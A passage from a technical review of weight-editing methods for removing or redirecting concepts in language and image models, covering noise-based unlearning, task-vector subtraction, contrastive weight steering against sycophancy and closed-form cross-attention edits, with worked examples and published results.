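Yang and colleagues give three reasons for choosing noise over zeroing: it preserves the statistical structure of the weights, its strength can vary smoothly, and it can target one layer at a time. The last is not an advantage, since zeroing can also target one layer. Smooth control is useful, but shrinking weights part of the way to zero provides it too.

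### Noise followed by imitation

In some methods for language models, noise is one step in a longer procedure. The method in Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, is called UNDO and begins with ordinary training that suppresses an unwanted skill. The editor then damages a copy of the suppressed model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed holds the suppressed model's weights, and N holds random numbers of the size used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old weight to remove, and the noise scale β sets how much noise to add. Finally, the editor trains the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy should recover the abilities that the suppressed model still shows, but not the suppressed ones.

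Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in their main comparison with other methods. With these settings, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.012. If α and β are both 1, none of the old weight remains and the copy starts as a new random network.

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on small models they trained for the experiments. A 100-million-weight model learned English and Korean, and Korean was the target for removal. A 300-million-weight model learned arithmetic, and multiplication and division were the target. The visible loss of ability came from the initial unlearning training, before any noise was added. In the arithmetic model, this training cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 per cent, and on addition and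 subtraction from 88 to 80 per cent.

The later steps are meant to make the skill harder to train back. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ran up to 500 training steps on the finished models with the removed material, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery.

A higher α made recovery slower but required more computing to repair the copy. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with α, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. β mattered much less, and values between 0.05 and 0.5 usually worked at least as well as 1.

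In the most realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. Even so, the model became harder to retrain, though its score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.88 per cent on average. They attribute that loss to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

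In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two models to imitate a third that had never seen Korean. One started from the original bilingual weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the third model, but the one that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster. What remains of the old weights clearly affects relearning, which helps explain why damaging them matters. It is less clear whether noise removes those remnants better than shrinking does, because the experiment that varied β did not include β = 0.

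### Noise before fine-tuning

GRIN adds noise earlier, before fine-tuning. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, first score each weight by dividing the size of its gradient on the text to be forgotten by the size of its gradient on the text to be kept. A small constant added to the divisor prevents division by almost zero. They then add noise with a variance between 0.0001 and 0.01 to the highest-scoring weights and fine-tune only those weights. They reason that a well-trained model has small gradients, which slow further training, and that noise makes them larger.

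They report results with and without noise for three choices of weights: their own mask, a mask from an earlier method called WAGLE, and all the weights. One test measures how often the model still produces the key words of the right answer about invented authors. Another uses multiple-choice questions about computer security, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Lower scores are better throughout, and each cell gives the score without noise, then with it.

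| Test and training method | GRIN's mask | WAGLE's mask | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, training on refusals | 1.6% → 1.5% | 3.6% → 1.6% | 2.7% → 1.7% |
| Authors, raising the error on facts to forget | 57.0% → 57.7% | 40.0% → 22.0% | 31.0% → 31.8% |
| Authors, training against the old answers | 7.0% → 12.0% | 0.6% → 0.5% | 0.7% → 0.5% |
| Security, training against the old answers | 28.0% → 26.0% | 27.4% → 29.0% | 28.2% → 27.5% |

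Noise improved forgetting in eight of the twelve comparisons and worsened it in four, and most of the differences are small. The one large improvement, from 40 to 22 per cent, came with a drop from 66.5 to 45 per cent in accuracy on the authors the model should have remembered. Only the first row supports Anjarlekar and Pombra's statement that noise consistently enhances forgetting.

Adding noise helped the model retain more in some cases. When all the weights were trained against the old answers, adding noise first raised accuracy on the remembered authors from 32.7 to 42.8 per cent and slightly improved forgetting. But the noisy versions also had an extra setting to tune, with three noise levels tried. Each figure is an average of three runs with no spread reported, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

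In one example, when asked about an invented author's book, the GRIN model responds that it can't provide an answer. This refusal is a sensible replacement for the forgotten fact, but it comes from the fine-tuning, which used a list of refusals as the target answers. The paper doesn't report what the model produces after noise is added but before fine-tuning.

### Can noise produce a chosen replacement?

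None of these studies shows that noise alone can redirect a model's outputs from the target concept to a replacement chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the object had disappeared but not what replaced it. The aphasia studies recorded what replaced the correct names, such as "corn" for peas, but the researchers had not chosen those replacements. In UNDO and GRIN, training determined the final outputs.

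There is also a geometric reason to expect noise to steer poorly. Suppose a layer outputs 768 numbers, and the editor wants to change them from their values for "church" to their values for "barn". Noise moves the output in a random direction, and typically only about 3.6 per cent (1/√768) of that movement lies along the line between the two. To move the output the full distance along that line, the noise would typically have to move it about 28 times as far overall, nearly all of it at right angles to the line. Half of all draws would also move the output away from "barn".

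Making many draws of noise and keeping the best one helps little. The best of 1,000 would typically have about 12 per cent of its movement in the right direction. The steering would then come from the selection, which requires the editor to know which direction leads to "barn". An editor who knows that direction can compute the change directly and add it to the weights as an offset.

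## What happens when a learned offset is added or subtracted?

One way to steer a model away from a concept is to fine-tune a copy of the model to produce that concept, then subtract the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method.

### Subtracting a task vector

If θ holds the original weights and θ_ft holds the copy's weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

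τ = θ_ft − θ

and the edited model has the weights

θ′ = θ − aτ

where a is the edit strength. Adding τ once would simply reproduce the copy. Subtracting it takes the weights somewhere no training run has been, so the editor has to test whether the model still works there.

The three weights from the first section, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), show why subtraction can be selective. Training on a single input changes each weight in proportion to the input number it multiplies. A little training to raise the output for the target (2, 0, 1) might therefore give the task vector (0.4, 0, 0.2).

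| Input | Before the edit | Task vector subtracted once | Task vector subtracted 2.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2, 0, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Unrelated (0, 2, 1) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.18 |
| Overlapping (1, 2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.16 |

The target's output falls most because the task vector points along the target's input. The other two outputs fall by a fifth and two-fifths as much, in line with their overlap with the target. So this offset, unlike noise, has a preferred direction. But it contains no information about the replacement concept, whose output was −0.5. The editor can reach that value only by trying different strengths, and too high a strength overshoots it.

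In a deep network, subtracting τ has the opposite effect of adding it only while the change is small enough for the outputs to respond roughly linearly. Selectivity also depends on what *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls weight disentanglement, which means that moving the weights along one task's vector changes the model's outputs on that task but not on others.

The copy also has to start from the same weights as the model being edited. Song and Zheng explain that two networks trained separately can compute the same function with their intermediate values in a different order. Subtracting one network's weights from the other's would then pair unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order.

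Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on CLIP, which can also classify pictures. They chose eight target tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and removed one at a time. ImageNet classification was the ability to preserve. These are the results for the largest of three CLIP models:

| Edit | Average accuracy on the target tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
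| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random offset of the same size in each layer | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training to increase the error on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random offset lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the learned one but barely affected the target tasks, so the offset's direction matters. Training the model to make more errors on the target tasks removed its ability to do them more thoroughly, but also ruined nearly everything else it could do.

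The drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent, but accuracy on scene recognition fell only from 68.3 to 50.8. Photographs of scenes probably have more in common with ImageNet than handwritten digits do, which would make them harder to remove without side effects. ImageNet accuracy was 74.9 per cent after the digit edit but 72.6 after the scene edit, even though the scene edit had a much weaker effect on its target task.

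The digit score of 2.7 per cent is also surprisingly low, since random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. To score so far below that, the model must still have some information about which digit is in the picture, so the edit seems to have steered it away from the right answer without erasing that information.

In a text experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, after which 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the toxic share from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on civil comments instead gave a toxic share of 1.8 per cent and a perplexity of 17.2, so subtraction worked better in this test. The test used 1,000 outputs, so the comparison is between about 8 toxic texts and 18.

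### Training that ignores the prompt

In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), Pham, Marshall and colleagues applied subtraction to image generators. They wanted an edit that would still work when a user asks for the concept in an unexpected way. Many erasure methods train the model to respond differently to the concept's name. They found that one of these methods, ESD, worked only for prompts close to "Van Gogh", and that embeddings far from the name could still produce his style.

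Their own method fine-tunes the copy on pictures of the target concept with an empty caption. Because the training never involves the concept's name, the copy has to become more likely to draw the concept in general, not only when it sees the name. Subtracting the change should then make the concept less likely whatever words a user chooses. This isn't guaranteed, because an unusual prompt could still push the model towards the concept more strongly than the edit pushes it away.

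The first experiment tried to remove the digit 0 from a small diffusion model that draws handwritten digits. One version of the model was given ordinary fine-tuning to draw the other nine digits when the prompt asked for a 0. The other version was made by fine-tuning a copy to draw only zeros, whatever the prompt, and subtracting the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model.

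| Model | Draws a 0 when asked for one | Draws the other digits correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.4% | 97.3% |

The two edits look almost equally good on this test. But the small model's prompt is a list of eight numbers, so Pham and colleagues could search a grid covering the whole range of prompts. With five values for each number, the grid contains 390,625 prompts, and some of them made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. The model edited with a task vector was much less likely to draw a 0, even with the worst prompt they found. Nobody can search a full-sized image model's prompts this way, so this is the most complete evidence that ignoring the prompt in training helps.

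For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they fine-tuned the U-Net for 1,000 steps on 30 pictures of each target, half real and half generated by the model. They removed the ten standard ImageNet objects one at a time and measured how often a classifier recognised the object when the prompt named it. They measured this again after an attack called Concept Inversion, which trains a new word embedding on pictures of the object until the edited model draws it.

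| Edit | Object recognised when named | Object recognised after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | not tested |
| Task vector subtracted | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ESD, which fine-tunes the model against the name | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE, which solves for an offset with a formula | 2.9% | 59.4% |

When the prompt names the object, the task vector is the least effective of the three edits. It left French horns in 26.1 per cent of pictures and parachutes in 19.2 per cent. It outperforms the other two edits only under attack, when they mostly fail.

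The 0.2 per cent is hard to take at face value, though. Naming the object worked 10.8 per cent of the time, so an attack that searches for the best embedding should have done at least as well, but it did worse for all ten objects. The attack evidently missed prompts that work, including the object's name, and a better one might recover more. The result shows that this attack is much less effective against a task vector, but it doesn't show that the objects are gone.

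Pham and colleagues also don't report, alongside these ten results, how well the same edited models drew other things, so some of the protection could come from edits strong enough to damage the models more generally. They didn't measure what the models drew in place of the objects either.

### Choosing the strength and the layers

Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength, a, by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the highest that preserved at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy on ImageNet. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses this rule. The rule limits damage to the ability being preserved but doesn't guarantee any particular amount of removal, as the result for scenes shows.

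Pham and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked how strong the edit must be to suppress the target for many different inputs. Testing the concept's name alone would be misleading, because a weak edit can already suppress that. They therefore developed a procedure called Diverse Inversion:

1. Train new word embeddings that each make the unedited model draw the target. An embedding counts as good if the model predicts the noise in pictures of the target accurately when given that embedding as its prompt.
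2. Keep the embeddings varied. Pham and colleagues used 100, spread evenly over five ranges of similarity to the concept's name, and limited how similar those within a range could be to one another.
3. Edit the model at some strength and generate a picture from each embedding and from the name.
4. Compute the CLIP similarity between each picture and the concept's name, and take the highest value as the Erasure Score.
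5. Repeat at other strengths, and compare the Erasure Score with how well the model still draws six unrelated subjects, including Brad Pitt and a garbage truck.

The score is a maximum because one working prompt is enough to bring the concept back. If 99 pictures have a similarity of 0.18 and one has 0.31, the average is about 0.18 and looks safe, but the Erasure Score is 0.31.

The number of embeddings affected how well the erasure resisted attack. In an example with Van Gogh's style, Pham and colleagues raised the strength until the Erasure Score fell below 0.24. With fewer than five embeddings, a low strength met this threshold, but Concept Inversion could still recover the style. Meeting it with more embeddings required a higher strength, which resisted the attack.

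The procedure has two weak points. It finds its embeddings on the unedited model, while an attacker can look for new ones after the edit. It also relies on CLIP similarity, which doesn't reliably separate pictures in Van Gogh's style from others, as an earlier section reported. A bad choice of embeddings does limited damage, because they influence only the strength and the choice of layers, not the offset itself.

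Robust removal needed a considerably higher strength than suppressing the name, and the higher strength harmed unrelated pictures. The sampler may be part of the reason. It multiplies any shift in the prediction made with the prompt by α, commonly 7.5. If an edit shifts the predictions with and without the prompt equally, the difference between them stays the same and the sampler doesn't amplify the shift. Training with an empty caption directly changes the prediction made without a prompt, so the sampler may amplify its effect much less.

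To reduce the damage, Pham and colleagues subtracted the task vector from only some of the U-Net's layers:

θ′ = θ − a(M ⊙ τ)

where the mask M is 1 in the layers to edit and 0 elsewhere. A copy trained to draw French horns changes throughout the network, but some of those changes may contribute little to French horns and a lot to the side effects. Leaving out certain blocks gave a better balance between removal and preservation. The best choice of blocks varied from one concept to another, so the editor has to repeat the search for each concept.

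Strengths may not be comparable across studies, because the size of the edit is the strength, a, times the length of the task vector, τ. Lu and colleagues trained on 500 pictures for 200 steps and used a strength of 1.75, while Pham and colleagues trained on 30 pictures for 1,000 steps. In Ilharco and colleagues' image classifiers, the direction of the task vector settled early in fine-tuning, which suggests that longer training may change its length more than its direction. Reporting the length of aτ would make strengths easier to compare.

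### Training two copies in opposite directions

A plain task vector includes everything the copy learned, even things the editor did not want to change. Suppose an editor wants to make a language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. If the sycophantic training examples are also short, subtracting the task vector may make the model's answers longer as well as less sycophantic.

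Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, address this by training a second copy towards the opposite behaviour. They call the method contrastive weight steering. If θ₊ holds the weights of the sycophantic copy and θ₋ those of its opposite, the offset is

δ = θ₊ − θ₋

and the edited model has the weights θ − aδ. Whatever both copies learned cancels out. For example, suppose training the first copy moves it 3 units towards agreeing with users and 5 units towards short answers, and training the second moves it 2 units away from agreeing and also 5 towards short answers. The difference is 3 − (−2) = 5 units of agreement and 5 − 5 = 0 units of shortness.

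Subtracting one training run's weights from the other's can't cancel anything that varies along with the behaviour. If the sycophantic answers are warmer than the others, the offset will include warmth, and subtracting it from the model will make the model colder. The offset will also include random differences between the two training runs.

The second copy also partly solves the problem of what replaces the target. Subtracting δ subtracts the first copy's change and adds the second's, so the model moves towards an example of the alternative behaviour. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, had earlier used the difference between models trained on contrasting styles to control how strongly a model writes in a given style.

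Fierro and Roger made their training data by instructing the model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers. They used LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices.

They compared the result with activation steering by persona vectors, which are ordinary steering vectors computed for a personality trait. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than the tests in earlier work on activation steering did, weight steering had a stronger effect before it degraded the model's general abilities. The difference was largest in what the answers claimed, while activation steering did more to change their tone.

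In a second experiment, a model became sycophantic as a side effect of fine-tuning on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always suggests the correct answer. It was then tested on problems in which the suggestion is always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy offset made the model less likely to go along with the wrong suggestions and preserved the mathematics it had learned. Weight steering also did better than activation steering here.

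Fine-tuning on school mathematics can make a model more willing to answer harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. A similar offset, built from a narrow set of extremely harmful requests, restored some of the model's refusals, but activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data also worked well, so someone who controls the training may not need the offset.

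Fierro and Roger note that they tested side effects only on narrow sets of multiple-choice questions. These tests could miss many side effects, because a model can still choose correctly among four answers after its long answers have become repetitive or its tone has changed. They also compared their method mainly with one form of activation steering.

An offset against sycophancy could make a model disagree with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found this problem in activation steering, where a direction meant to reduce sycophantic agreement also reduced agreement with correct statements. The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations, but the steering direction affected both equally. A weight offset could have the same flaw if the second copy learned mostly to contradict people. A test for this would have users make true claims as well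 as false ones.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested the method independently on refusals. They trained one copy to refuse harmful requests and another to comply, and added the difference to six models from the Llama and Gemma families to steer them away from complying. The weight edit was confined to the second matrix in each feed-forward layer. For requests related to crime, their results average out as follows:

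| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | About 1% |
| Activation steering | 81% | 43% |
| Activation steering only when a classifier flags the prompt | 71% | 16% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 82% | 9% |

Weight steering and ordinary activation steering blocked about the same share of harmful requests, but activation steering also blocked more than four times as many harmless ones. The comparison somewhat favours weight steering, because its offset was specific to crime while activation steering used one general direction for refusal. Weight steering also outperformed activation steering with a classifier, which is a fairer comparison.

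Kasliwal and colleagues then restricted the offset to a mask of less than 5 per cent of the weights, chosen for their effect on refusals. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4 to 2.6 per cent and refusals of crime-related ones only from 86.0 to 83.6. The mask was less useful for hate speech, where four of the six models refused at least as many harmless requests with the masked edit as with the unmasked one. Part of the improvement for crime may come from tuning, since Kasliwal and colleagues say they chose the strength of the masked edit with a limit on needless refusals.

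### When does a weight offset act like an added vector?

These comparisons treat weight edits and activation steering as rivals, but in one case they are identical. A layer with weights W and bias b computes Wx + b. If a steering program adds a fixed vector v with strength m, the result is

(Wx + b) + mv = Wx + (b + mv)

which is what the layer would compute if its bias were b + mv. This is why Xu and colleagues could treat a steering vector as a change to the bias.

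In the example with three weights, lowering the bias by 2.4 brings the target output from 1.9 to −0.5, as the task vector did. But it also lowers the other two outputs by 2.4, while the task vector lowered them by only 0.48 and 0.96. A fixed vector can match a weight offset D exactly only if Dx is the same for every input x that matters.

A feed-forward layer adds a non-linear function. In the notation of the first section, it computes h = σ(W₁z) and then W₂h. For small offsets D₁ and D₂ to the two matrices, the output changes by approximately

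D₂h + W₂(σ′ ⊙ D₁z)

where σ′ holds the slope of σ at each intermediate value. Adding a small vector v to the layer's input z changes the output by approximately

W₂(σ′ ⊙ W₁v)

The second expression matches the last part of the first if W₁v = D₁z, but it has no term corresponding to D₂h. Adila and colleagues find that the same term is missing in the more elaborate feed-forward layers of recent language models. They conclude that steering should act after the layer, where an added vector can supply both parts of the change.

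The match still holds only for small changes and for one input at a time. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn task vectors into fixed steering vectors and work out how large the errors can get. Let g(x) be the rate at which an activation changes as the strength a of the task vector rises from zero. Then

activation after the edit = activation before + a × g(x) + remainder

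To get one vector for all prompts, Kunda and colleagues average g(x) over many of them. The approximation has two errors. The first is the remainder, whose upper bound grows with the square of the strength a, so doubling a can make this error four times as large. The second is the difference between g(x) for a particular prompt and the average. It is small if the task vector affects every prompt in much the same way, but a selective edit is meant to affect some prompts more than others.

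Kunda and colleagues report that these vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing activation steering methods, whether for one behaviour or several at once. Fine-tuning can therefore be a good way to find a direction even if the final edit is an activation vector.

Larger differences arise because a block in a language model also passes its input around the feed-forward layer and adds it to the result. Its output is x + F(x), where F is the feed-forward layer. Adila and colleagues prove that changing the last matrix of F leaves the x part alone, whereas steering after the block changes x and F(x) together. (Their steering multiplies the activations by a learned matrix, so it is more flexible than adding a fixed vector.) A one-number version, in which F keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, shows the consequence:

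| Input x | Original output, x + F(x) | Weight edit that removes F | Steering that halves the output | Steering that adds −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −4 |

All three edits give the same output for an input of 2, so they look equally good if the target concept produces that input. An input of −2 could belong to a preserved concept, and only the weight edit leaves its output unchanged. Steering can be better when the output for −2 needs to change, since this weight edit can't change it.

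In practice, the two approaches can still come close. Adila and colleagues trained their steering matrices on six reasoning and question-answering tasks. Depending on the model, average accuracy was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below that of full fine-tuning, with at most about 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. (The conference version gives a gap of 0.4 to 1.5 per cent.) With only a fixed vector at each layer, the gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. But these experiments taught the models tasks rather than removing anything. Adila and colleagues also warn that their theory may fail for large changes, which is a problem for task vectors because robust removal seems to need high strengths.

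Some of the advantage Fierro and Roger found for weight steering may come from training, since their offset came from fine-tuning, while persona vectors are averages of activations. Xu and colleagues compared all three options on a benchmark that scores an edited model from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses a concept while following instructions and writing fluently.

| Edit | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights |
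|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Trained weight offsets | 1.45 to 1.64 | 1.13 to 1.43 |
| Trained steering vectors | 1.45 to 1.65 | 1.58 to 1.65 |
| Steering vector from average activations | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover three ways of training. Trained vectors did as well as trained weight offsets in one model and better in the other, and the vector made from averages came last in both. This suggests that activation steering's poor results have as much to do with how researchers usually compute the vector as with where they add it. This evidence is not conclusive, because the benchmark measures how well an edit adds a concept, while Fierro and Roger's main finding was about removing a behaviour on questions unlike those used for training.

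## How is an offset computed that sends one concept to another?

An editor who already knows what the model should draw instead of the target can solve for the offset directly, without the fine-tuning that a task vector needs. With zeroing, the remaining weights determine what the model draws instead. In Stable Diffusion, such edits usually change the key and value matrices of cross-attention. If both matrices produce the outputs for "church" that they used to produce for "barn", the rest of the network receives the signals for a barn.

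### The least-squares edit

Most of this work builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Let c be a target's text vector (its embedding), r its replacement's, and v\* = Wr the layer's original response to the replacement. The editor also lists text vectors p whose outputs should stay the same. The new weights W′ are those that make this total as small as possible:

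Σ |W′cᵢ − vᵢ\*|² + Σ |W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ|²

The first sum measures how far each target's output still is from its replacement's, and the second measures how far each preserved output has moved. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

W′ = (Σ vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ Wpⱼpⱼᵀ) N⁻¹, where N = Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ

A computer can evaluate this for every key and value matrix in less than a minute, without any pictures or training.

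The inverse N⁻¹ exists only if the listed vectors together cover every direction of the input, which a short list can't do when each vector has 768 numbers. The usual remedy is to add a third term that penalises any change to the weights. This term adds a multiple of the identity matrix to N. TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises, used only this penalty to protect other concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that the third term guarantees the inverse and also helps with preservation. The paper's method repeats the closed-form update in a way that leaves many of the edited weights at zero.

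The editor can choose v\* to suit the purpose. Gandikota and colleagues used the response to "art" to remove an artist's style, and the response to an empty prompt to moderate nudity. To balance the gender of people shown in a profession, they added the responses to words such as "male" and "female", and adjusted the amount of each by checking generated pictures. Over 35 professions, the average imbalance fell from the equivalent of an 83–17 split to about 61–39. With some tuning, the formula can therefore bring the output fairly close to a chosen result.

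In the object test, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent before the edit. Recognition of the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2 to 79.8 per cent, although the edit included no list of concepts to preserve.

### How far do preserved concepts move?

For a single target, subtracting the old weights from the solution leaves a simple offset:

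D = (v\* − Wc) cᵀN⁻¹

The part in brackets is a vector pointing from the layer's old output for the target towards its output for the replacement. The rest, cᵀN⁻¹, is a row vector that works as a detector. Its product with any input x determines how much of the bracketed vector the edit adds to the output for x. The edit therefore moves every output along the same line, by a distance that depends on the input.

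Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (a different team from the one that reran ConceptPrune) use this to analyse side effects in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a CVPR 2026 paper. They prove that a preserved vector p moves, relative to the target, by the ratio

|cᵀN⁻¹p| / |cᵀN⁻¹c|

Suppose the target is c = (1, 0), a related concept is p = (0.6, 0.8) and a distant one is q = (0, 1). If the editor lists only q for preservation, N is ccᵀ + qqᵀ, which is the identity matrix. The ratio is then 0.6, so p moves 60 per cent as far as the target. Adding p to the preserved list with a weight of 9 adds 9ppᵀ to N. The numerator of the ratio falls to 0.06 and the denominator to 0.676, so p moves about 9 per cent as far as the target.

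This table shows each movement as a share of the full distance from the target's old output to the replacement's:

| What the editor preserves | Target c | Related concept p | Distant concept q |
|---|---|---|---|
| q only | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| q, and p with a weight of 9 | 68% | 6% | 43%, in the opposite direction |

Protecting p leaves the target only two-thirds of the way to its replacement and moves q considerably, even though q is still on the list. A least-squares solution minimises the total error, so it can miss every individual goal, just as a best-fit line can miss every point on a graph.

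Real text vectors have far more than two dimensions, but a long list of concepts can still exceed them. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased the styles of some and listed the rest for preservation. With 100 styles erased, pictures for ordinary COCO captions had an FID of 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 erased, FID was 72.4 and the pictures no longer matched their captions well. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw properly. A simpler explanation may be that 1,000 constraints outnumber the layer's 768 inputs, and that each additional erased style adds another change to the outputs for everything else.

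### Double projection

Zhang and colleagues replace the compromise with a strict rule: the offset must not change the output for any listed concept at all. They first split the target's vector into a part that the preserved vectors can reproduce by adding and scaling, and a remainder c⊥ at right angles to all of them. The detector then responds only to the remainder:

D = (v\* − Wc) c⊥ᵀ / |c⊥|²

For every preserved p, c⊥ᵀp is zero, so Dp is zero as well. The target still receives the whole push, because c⊥ᵀc equals |c⊥|².

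In the example, protecting p leaves the remainder c⊥ = (0.64, −0.48). The target now moves 100 per cent of the way and p doesn't move, but q, if unlisted, moves 75 per cent as far in the opposite direction. Listing q as well would leave no remainder, so no edit would be possible. The offset grows as the target gets closer to something on the list. If c and p have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an unlisted vector of length 1 can move at most 1.25 times as far as the target. At a similarity of 0.99, it can move about seven times as far. Protecting cathedrals exactly could therefore cause large changes to concepts the editor forgot to list. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues protect only the directions that the preserved vectors share most strongly, which makes the protection inexact but leaves the edit more directions to use.

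This restriction on the offset is one of the method's two projections. The other, which is optional, constructs the replacement from several safe concepts that the editor names. It keeps the part of the target's vector that a combination of the safe concepts can reproduce. If the target is (1, 2, 2) and the safe concepts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the replacement is (1, 2, 0). This is 2 units from the target, whereas (1, 0, 0) alone is about 2.8 units away. A shorter distance generally means a smaller offset.

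Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the ten standard objects, one at a time. The figures are averages, and the drop is the loss of accuracy on the nine other objects:

| Edit | Stable Diffusion 1.4: target recognised | Stable Diffusion 1.4: drop for others | Flux: target recognised | Flux: drop for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | – | 90.6% | – |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
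| Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Two objects account for most of the difference in removal on Stable Diffusion. UCE left golf balls in 56 per cent of pictures and cassette players in 12 per cent. Over the remaining eight objects, the averages are 1.3 per cent for UCE and 0.8 per cent for double projection. UCE may do worse on those two because it edits only the last token of a name, so "golf" in "golf ball" keeps its old meaning. Double projection's advantage in preservation depends less on those two objects. When each of the remaining eight was removed, the other objects lost an average of 5.0 points under UCE and 1.9 under double projection.

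The guarantee is exact, yet the other objects still lost a little accuracy. The explanation is that the preserved list contains each concept's vector on its own, while in a real prompt the vector also carries a signal for the word's position and traces of the words around it. On Flux, Zhang and colleagues edited the layer that first turns words into vectors, before the model adds those signals, and the drop was smaller. (Their text gives UCE's drop on Flux as 23.9 per cent, but in their table that number is the share of targets still recognised.)

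Kumar and colleagues found larger side effects when they tested UCE as a baseline for their own method. On Flux, 12.6 per cent of pictures still showed the erased object, and accuracy on other objects was 82.3 per cent, compared with about 95 for the unedited model. On Infinity-8B, which builds a picture in stages from coarse to fine instead of removing noise, 24.7 per cent still showed the erased object, and accuracy on other objects fell from 96.4 to 69.4 per cent. They also found that removing styles one after another damaged the model more than removing them together. Each new solution is computed from the weights left by the last one, so earlier errors become part of the outputs it is meant to preserve, and it adds new errors.

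### Rotating the weights

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that the weakness lies in adding an offset at all. An ICML 2026 paper, it proposes multiplying the old weights by a rotation:

W′ = PW, where PᵀP = I

This can still be written as an offset, D = (P − I)W, but a heavily restricted one, because the rotation P changes the directions of the outputs while keeping their lengths and the angles between them.

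The argument for this restriction starts from an experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the key and value weights barely changed the cat. Rotating each column of weights separately ruined the picture, while rotating them all together turned the cat into something else but preserved the image quality. Sun and colleagues conclude that a concept's meaning depends on the direction of the weight columns, and that the model's general ability to generate images depends on the angles between them. A few pictures of one concept are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

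For a single target, the rotation P minimises the same two sums as UCE, with PW in place of W′. This problem has a known solution. Let the columns of A be the old outputs for the targets and the preserved concepts, and let the columns of B be the outputs they should have. The singular value decomposition factors BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ only stretches. The best P is UVᵀ. To protect the model in general, Sun and colleagues add a term averaged over all the words in 30,000 COCO captions, which an editor can compute once and reuse.

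A rotation preserves length, so it can send the target's output exactly to v\* only if the two have the same length. With many targets, the aim is looser still. Sending 100 people to 100 separate replacements creates conflicting demands, so the objective only discourages the targets' outputs from pointing in directions that none of the replacements use. A target can then end up between several replacements, which Sun and colleagues say limits the method's use for precise editing.

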